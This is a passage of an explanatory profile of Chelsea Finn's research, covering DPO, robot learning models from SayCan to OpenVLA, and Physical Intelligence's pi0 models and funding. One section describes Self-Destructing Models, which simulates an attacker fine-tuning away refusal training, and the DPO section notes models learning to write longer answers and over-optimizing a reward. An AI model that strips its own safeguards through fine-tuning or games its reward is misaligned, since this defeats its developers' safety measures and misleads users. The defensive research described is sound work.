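This has much the same form as the model of an expert in guided cost learning, and the same difficulty, because nobody can compute Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Guided cost learning estimated its Z from samples. For DPO the researchers instead rearranged the equation to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Preference data only compare two answers to the same prompt, so only the difference between their rewards matters. Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. Write y_w for the answer that people preferred and y_l for the other one. The standard model of such choices gives the probability of preferring y_w as σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is then

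L = −log σ(β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

Everything in it is a probability that the language models can compute directly. There is no separate reward model to train, and no need to generate answers during training.

At the start, π and π_ref are the same, so the difference is zero, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely as before and the other a tenth as likely, the predicted probability rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49. With a smaller β, the model would have to move further from the original to reach the same loss.

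DPO did as well as or better than the usual reinforcement learning method in tests on writing summaries and single replies in a conversation. Finn was the last author and advised the first three, Rafailov, Sharma and Mitchell, who were Stanford doctoral students. The paper was a runner-up for the outstanding paper award at the 2023 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Finn and several of the same colleagues studied DPO's weaknesses the following year. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) dealt with models learning to write longer answers, which people often prefer even when they are no better. Another paper looked at over-optimization, where further training makes the answers worse even as the reward goes up. DPO still has this problem without a separate reward model, because a reward is implicit in its loss and the preference data are still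 imperfect.

### Making harmful fine-tuning harder

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can fine-tune it, including for harmful purposes. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, since a few more gradient steps may undo it. *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), by Henderson, Finn and colleagues, used meta-learning to make harmful fine-tuning less effective. Finn was again the last author.

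Unlike in MAML, the researchers looked for starting parameters that adapt well to permitted uses but badly to a harmful one. During training, an inner loop plays the part of the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task. The outer loop then changes the starting parameters to make that attempt fail. In simplified form, it minimizes

L_good(θ) − λ L_bad(θ − α∇L_bad(θ))

where λ sets how much weight to give to blocking the harmful use. The second term measures the harmful task's loss after the attacker's step. If it measured the loss before that step, training could settle on parameters that look safe but that an attacker could quickly repair.

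In a small experiment, the researchers wanted a BERT-type language model, an older kind that is good at classifying text, to identify people's professions from short biographies but not their gender. Their method largely prevented the model from being fine-tuned to identify gender, without harming its performance on professions. The result doesn't show that the defence would work for a large chatbot, or against kinds of fine-tuning that the inner loop didn't include. An attacker with enough data and computing power can also always train another model, and the paper's subtitle, *Increasing the Costs of Harmful Dual Uses of Foundation Models*, describes a more modest aim than prevention.

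### Public statements on safety

Finn's clearest public commitment on safety is a research project about models that fail in unfamiliar conditions. The project is part of AI2050, a fellowship programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Schmidt Sciences' *Chelsea Finn* lists it under a hard problem that covers AI's shortcomings in safety, security and robustness, especially where failure could do serious harm. It dates the fellowship to 2023, but Finn's CV gives 2024.

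The project addresses a common problem in which models rely on patterns that hold only in their training data. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows grass, a model may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. Finn hypothesizes that a small amount of information aimed at such "misconceptions" can correct them. One result was Clarify (2024), a system that lets people correct a model in ordinary language.

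In 2023 Finn gave a talk called "Neural Networks Make Stuff Up. What Should We Do About It?" at Harvard and at a Women in Data Science conference. Finn also co-wrote papers on this problem, including one on fine-tuning language models to be more factual. Finn's curriculum vitae lists related workshops that Finn helped organize, including one on safety in robotics in 2021 and one on reliable and responsible foundation models in 2024. Finn told TIME, for *Chelsea Finn* (2026), that getting robots to a 99% success rate is "not a solved problem".

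All of this is about whether AI systems work as intended, so it isn't evidence of Finn's position on whether advanced AI could escape human control. Finn's August 2021 talk at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI isn't evidence of it either. The center is known for research on that risk, but Finn spoke about using meta-learning to give students feedback on their work.

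## How did work at Google lead to Physical Intelligence, and what has the company shown?

Finn was a research scientist at Google from 2018 to 2024 and ran the Stanford lab for most of that time. As an intern at Google, Finn had worked on predicting what a robot's camera would see next. The later Google work started instead from language models, which can't move anything but are trained on a great deal of text about sponges, spills and drawers. The robots of the time were limited to the objects in their own training data.

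### A language model as planner

SayCan (2022), whose many authors included Finn and Karol Hausman, used a language model to choose among skills that the robot already had, such as picking up a sponge or going to a table. The language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step, and a network trained by reinforcement learning estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The system multiplied the two estimates, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest product, then chose again.

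Suppose someone reports a spilled drink. The language model might give "find a vacuum cleaner" a score of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If there is a sponge nearby but no vacuum cleaner, the chances of success might be 0.1 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.8 for the sponge. The products are then 0.05 and 0.24, so the robot looks for the sponge.

However, the language model only chose from a fixed list of actions. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *RT-2* that the controllers that moved the arm in such systems did not benefit from what the language model had learned on the web.

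RT-1, also from 2022, improved the controller. It was a transformer with 35 million parameters that turned camera images and a written instruction into movements. To train it, Google had people teleoperate 13 robots in test kitchens for 17 months. They recorded more than 130,000 attempts at tasks such as opening drawers, according to Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. RT-1 did well on the tasks in that data, but much worse with new objects and rooms.

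### Movements as words

RT-2 removed the division between planner and controller. Finn, Hausman and the other researchers started with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. They trained it to produce robot movements the same way it produced words, and called the result a vision-language-action model.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so the team had to turn each movement into tokens. RT-2 used RT-1's scheme, which divides the range of each kind of movement into 256 equal bins and replaces the exact value with the number of its bin. One step of the robot then becomes eight whole numbers, such as

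1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217

The first number is a flag for whether to stop. The next three are changes in the gripper's position, the three after that are changes in its rotation, and the last is how far to open it. If the gripper could move up to 5 cm either way in one step, each bin would be about 0.4 mm wide. Bin 128 would mean almost no movement, bin 91 about 1.4 cm in one direction, and bin 241 about 4.4 cm in the other.

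The team used two vision-language models. One already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to stand for numbers. Neither model needed new parts. The robot sent the model a picture and the instruction, received eight numbers, moved a little, and sent a new picture. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, far too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and completed only one to three steps a second.

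The researchers kept training the model on web images and text alongside the robot data so that it would retain what it had already learned. This worked better than training on robot data alone.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks but succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. The best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1 on instructions that required knowledge absent from the robot data, such as moving a can to a particular celebrity's photograph. Lee reports that Hausman recalled the test with a picture of Taylor Swift as the moment when the idea "clicked".

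RT-2's advantage over RT-1 seems to have come from its web training rather than its size, because a 5-billion-parameter version that Brohan and colleagues trained from scratch on the robot data did very poorly. The web training did not teach the robot any new motions, though. RT-2 could pick up a rock as an improvised hammer because it had learned to pick things up, but it had not learned from the web how to hammer.

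### An open model from Stanford

RT-2 belonged to Google, and outside researchers couldn't download or fine-tune it. Finn's Stanford group and partners at Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and elsewhere built an alternative, *OpenVLA* (2024), and released the model, its code and its training recipe. Moo Jin Kim was the first author and Finn the last.

OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters and was trained for two weeks on 64 graphics processors. Its training data were 970,000 robot demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection that pools more than 70 datasets from different laboratories and robots. Its action tokens are much like RT-2's, but it sets the bins by the range that contains the middle 98% of movements. RT-2 set them by the largest and smallest movements in the data, so a single stray movement of 50 cm in one direction would make every bin 5.5 times wider than in the 5 cm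 example above.

Across 29 tasks on two kinds of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on some of the same pooled data. Most of that lead came from one robot, and the two models were about equal on the other, which was Google's own. RT-2-X was better at instructions that relied on web knowledge, probably because it kept training on web data alongside robot data and OpenVLA did not. OpenVLA's larger and cleaner robot dataset may explain much of its overall lead, since RT-2-X learned from only 350,000 demonstrations.

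When the researchers adapted OpenVLA to a new robot arm, training only the last layer gave a 30% success rate, compared with 70% for training the whole network. The vision layers had to change too. This differs from the research on MAML, where adapting only the last layer worked nearly as well as adapting the whole network. LoRA, a method that makes small adjustments throughout the network, reached 68% with OpenVLA while training only 1.4% as many parameters. It needed one graphics processor for 10 to 15 hours, so a university lab could run it.

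OpenVLA was still slow and unreliable, with success rates typically below 90%. It produced about six movements a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, while ALOHA runs at 50. Each ALOHA movement consists of 14 numbers, so a model that writes one token per number would have to produce 700 tokens a second. A follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), dropped the action tokens and had the network output the numbers directly. Finn's company had also moved away from action tokens by then.

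### Seven founders

Physical Intelligence started in San Francisco in 2024. AI Engineer's *Physical Intelligence* lists seven founders: Hausman (the chief executive), Finn, Sergey Levine, Brian Ichter, Quan Vuong, Adnan Esmail and Lachy Groom, a former executive at the payments company Stripe. The first five had all worked on RT-2, and Levine had been one of Finn's doctoral advisers.

The company makes models for other companies' robots. Its researchers explained in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that it has to create its own datasets, because nobody has a ready-made supply of data on robot actions comparable to the text on the internet.

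TIME put Finn on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI in August 2026. Finn told the magazine, "The other co-founders talk to the people, and I talk to the robots." In March 2026, Wikipedia's article on Finn used the past tense for Finn's work at Physical Intelligence, but this appears to be a mistake. TIME and Finn's web page called Finn a co-founder that August, and a company profile from November 2026 still names Finn in the founding team without mentioning a departure.

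### How π0 makes a movement

The company's first general model, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), came out in October 2024. Like RT-2, it builds on a vision-language model and takes written instructions. Physical Intelligence trained it on data from several kinds of robot, and users can prompt it with a task or fine-tune it for a harder one. It differs from RT-2 mainly in producing actions as continuous numbers, using flow matching, a method also used in some image generators.

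Flow matching starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a movement. Write a for a demonstrated movement, ε for random noise of the same size, and t for progress from 0 to 1. During training, the software mixes the two:

x = (1 − t)ε + t·a

As t rises, x moves in a straight line from the noise ε to the movement a, at a constant velocity of a − ε. The network receives x, t, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict that velocity. For example, if the noise is 2 and the demonstrated value is 10, the correct velocity is 8 everywhere on the line.

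When the robot runs, the software has no demonstrated movement to work from, so it starts with fresh noise. It then repeatedly uses the network to predict a velocity and moves the numbers a little in that direction. If the velocity stayed at 8, each of ten steps would add 0.8, and the value would go from 2 to 10.

The numbers here represent a chunk of upcoming movements for every joint, much as in ACT, ALOHA's learning method. The network refines them all together in a few passes without rounding them into bins, whereas RT-2 had to output its numbers one after another.

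Flow matching also works when demonstrators pass an obstacle on different sides, the problem from Finn's early work on imitation. The first small steps may point towards the middle, but once x drifts to one side, the network's predictions move it further that way. Different noise leads to different paths, almost all of which go around the obstacle. RT-2's tokens can also represent both options, so the advantage of flow matching is mainly speed and precision.

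### New homes, practice and new bodies

The next model, π0.5 (2025), was meant to work in places the robot had never been. The newsletter writer rayansmalik, in *Startups to Join*, reports that it succeeded about 80% of the time in unfamiliar homes, although only 2.4% of its training data came from mobile robots working in homes. The rest included data from other robots and from the web. This extends the idea behind RT-2 so that a robot can benefit from other robots' experience as well as from text and pictures.

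These models learned mostly by copying people, which limits how fast and reliable they can become. In November 2025, the company released π*0.6, which also learns from practice. The robot attempts a task by itself, and a person takes over when it goes wrong. A second network learns to estimate, from moment to moment, how close the robot is to finishing. The software uses those estimates to label each movement good or bad, depending on whether it brought the robot closer to success than expected. The policy then trains on all the movements and their labels. When the robot is in use, the policy is given the "good" label to steer it toward good movements.

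This is a form of reinforcement learning similar enough to ordinary imitation to work with a very large model. The company says the method more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and halved failure rates. In one test, according to TIME, the robot assembled and labelled 59 boxes for chocolates without interruption.

This kind of practice produces a separate specialist model for each task. In April 2026, the company claimed that π0.7, a single general model, does as well as those specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and also follows new instructions in settings outside its training.

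The company's most interesting reported result is that a skill transferred from one type of robot to another. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), π0.7 folded clothes with two industrial arms, although every folding demonstration in its training data came from much smaller, hobby-grade hardware. The model had used the industrial arms before, but only for other tasks. It could not replay the recorded movements, because arms of a different size have to approach the cloth differently. All these results come from the company, and outside laboratories would find them hard to check without access to its newest models.

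### Opening the models to other companies

That access began to widen on 13 October 2026, when the company released a test version of an API, a service through which other developers can use its models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how a developer uploads demonstrations, fine-tunes a model on the company's computers, and runs it over the network. The developer then uses the robot's failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

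The examples extend beyond kitchens. In Utah, a wheel loader from a company called Actor scoops up material and loads it into a dump truck in a commercial deployment, with nobody in the cab. Another company, Almond, spent four days using the API to teach its two-armed robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. Some early users had trouble with network connections, which is more serious for a moving machine than for a chatbot.

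Physical Intelligence's valuation has grown faster than its business. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported that the company had raised $600 million in a round led by CapitalG, a fund owned by Google's parent company. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion* (2026) reported talks about a round at a valuation of more than $11 billion. That round closed at $11.5 billion, according to later Bloomberg reporting cited in Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). DefiLlama's data page *Physical Intelligence* (2026) dates it to 21 May. By late October the company was in talks to raise at least another $1 billion at about $20 billion, but DefiLlama listed no such round as of 22 November. Bloomberg's sources said that the company had no revenue yet. Its rival Skild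 AI said in September that its annualized revenue had passed $100 million.

### Any task, and 99%

Finn's stated aim is a model that can do "any task in any environment on any robot". In the same TIME profile, Finn says that reaching a 99% success rate is not a solved problem. Vuong and another company researcher, Jost Tobias Springenberg, said in a 2025 talk that the general goal still needed several scientific breakthroughs, according to AI Engineer.

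Even 99% reliability is a modest standard for a factory. A robot that packs one box a minute at that rate will fail about five times in an eight-hour shift, and a job with ten steps, each 99% reliable, will succeed only about 90% of the time. The run of 59 chocolate boxes is consistent with 99% reliability, since a robot that good would achieve it a little more than half the time. But a robot with a 95% success rate would also achieve it about once in twenty tries. The run also covered only one task, which the robot had practised.

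For now, the company's robots need human help. An earlier model, π0.6, packs real orders in customers' warehouses every day, but Physical Intelligence acknowledges that a person steps in when it gets stuck. The corrections become training data, which is a sensible way to improve, though they also cost money.

Andrew O'Shei, who teaches app development in Paris, thinks this cost is the real obstacle. O'Shei argues in *Physical AI funding cannot bypass deployment economics* (2026) that a person can reread a chatbot's faulty summary, but a robot's mistake on a conveyor stops the line, and enough stoppages wipe out the savings on labour. On this view, a high valuation reflects investors' enthusiasm and is weak evidence of reliability. O'Shei is writing about the whole industry, and one complaint, that training in simulation doesn't prepare a robot for worn parts and drifting sensors, applies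 less to Physical Intelligence, which trains largely on real robots. The point about stoppages does apply, and the company could answer it by publishing how often people have to step in.

Other companies disagree about what robots are missing. Genesis AI, which raised $500 million in November 2026, designs human-sized robotic hands, a glove for recording demonstrations, a simulator and a model to work together, according to *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* (Voss, 2026). If good hands and matching data are the bottleneck, a model meant for everyone's robots starts at a disadvantage. The clothes-folding result is the best evidence against this view, though moving a skill from small arms to large ones is probably easier than from a simple gripper to a human-like hand.

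Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, is relying on videos of people. 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that users in 108 countries had uploaded more than 16 million videos of everyday tasks to Figure's platform in four months. The article also covers an interview with Levine, including the argument that a model may learn better from other sources if it first learns how the physical world works from real robot data. If so, a company with plenty of robot data could make good use of the videos later. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects the field's real breakthrough in two or three years, or in five to ten if progress is slow.
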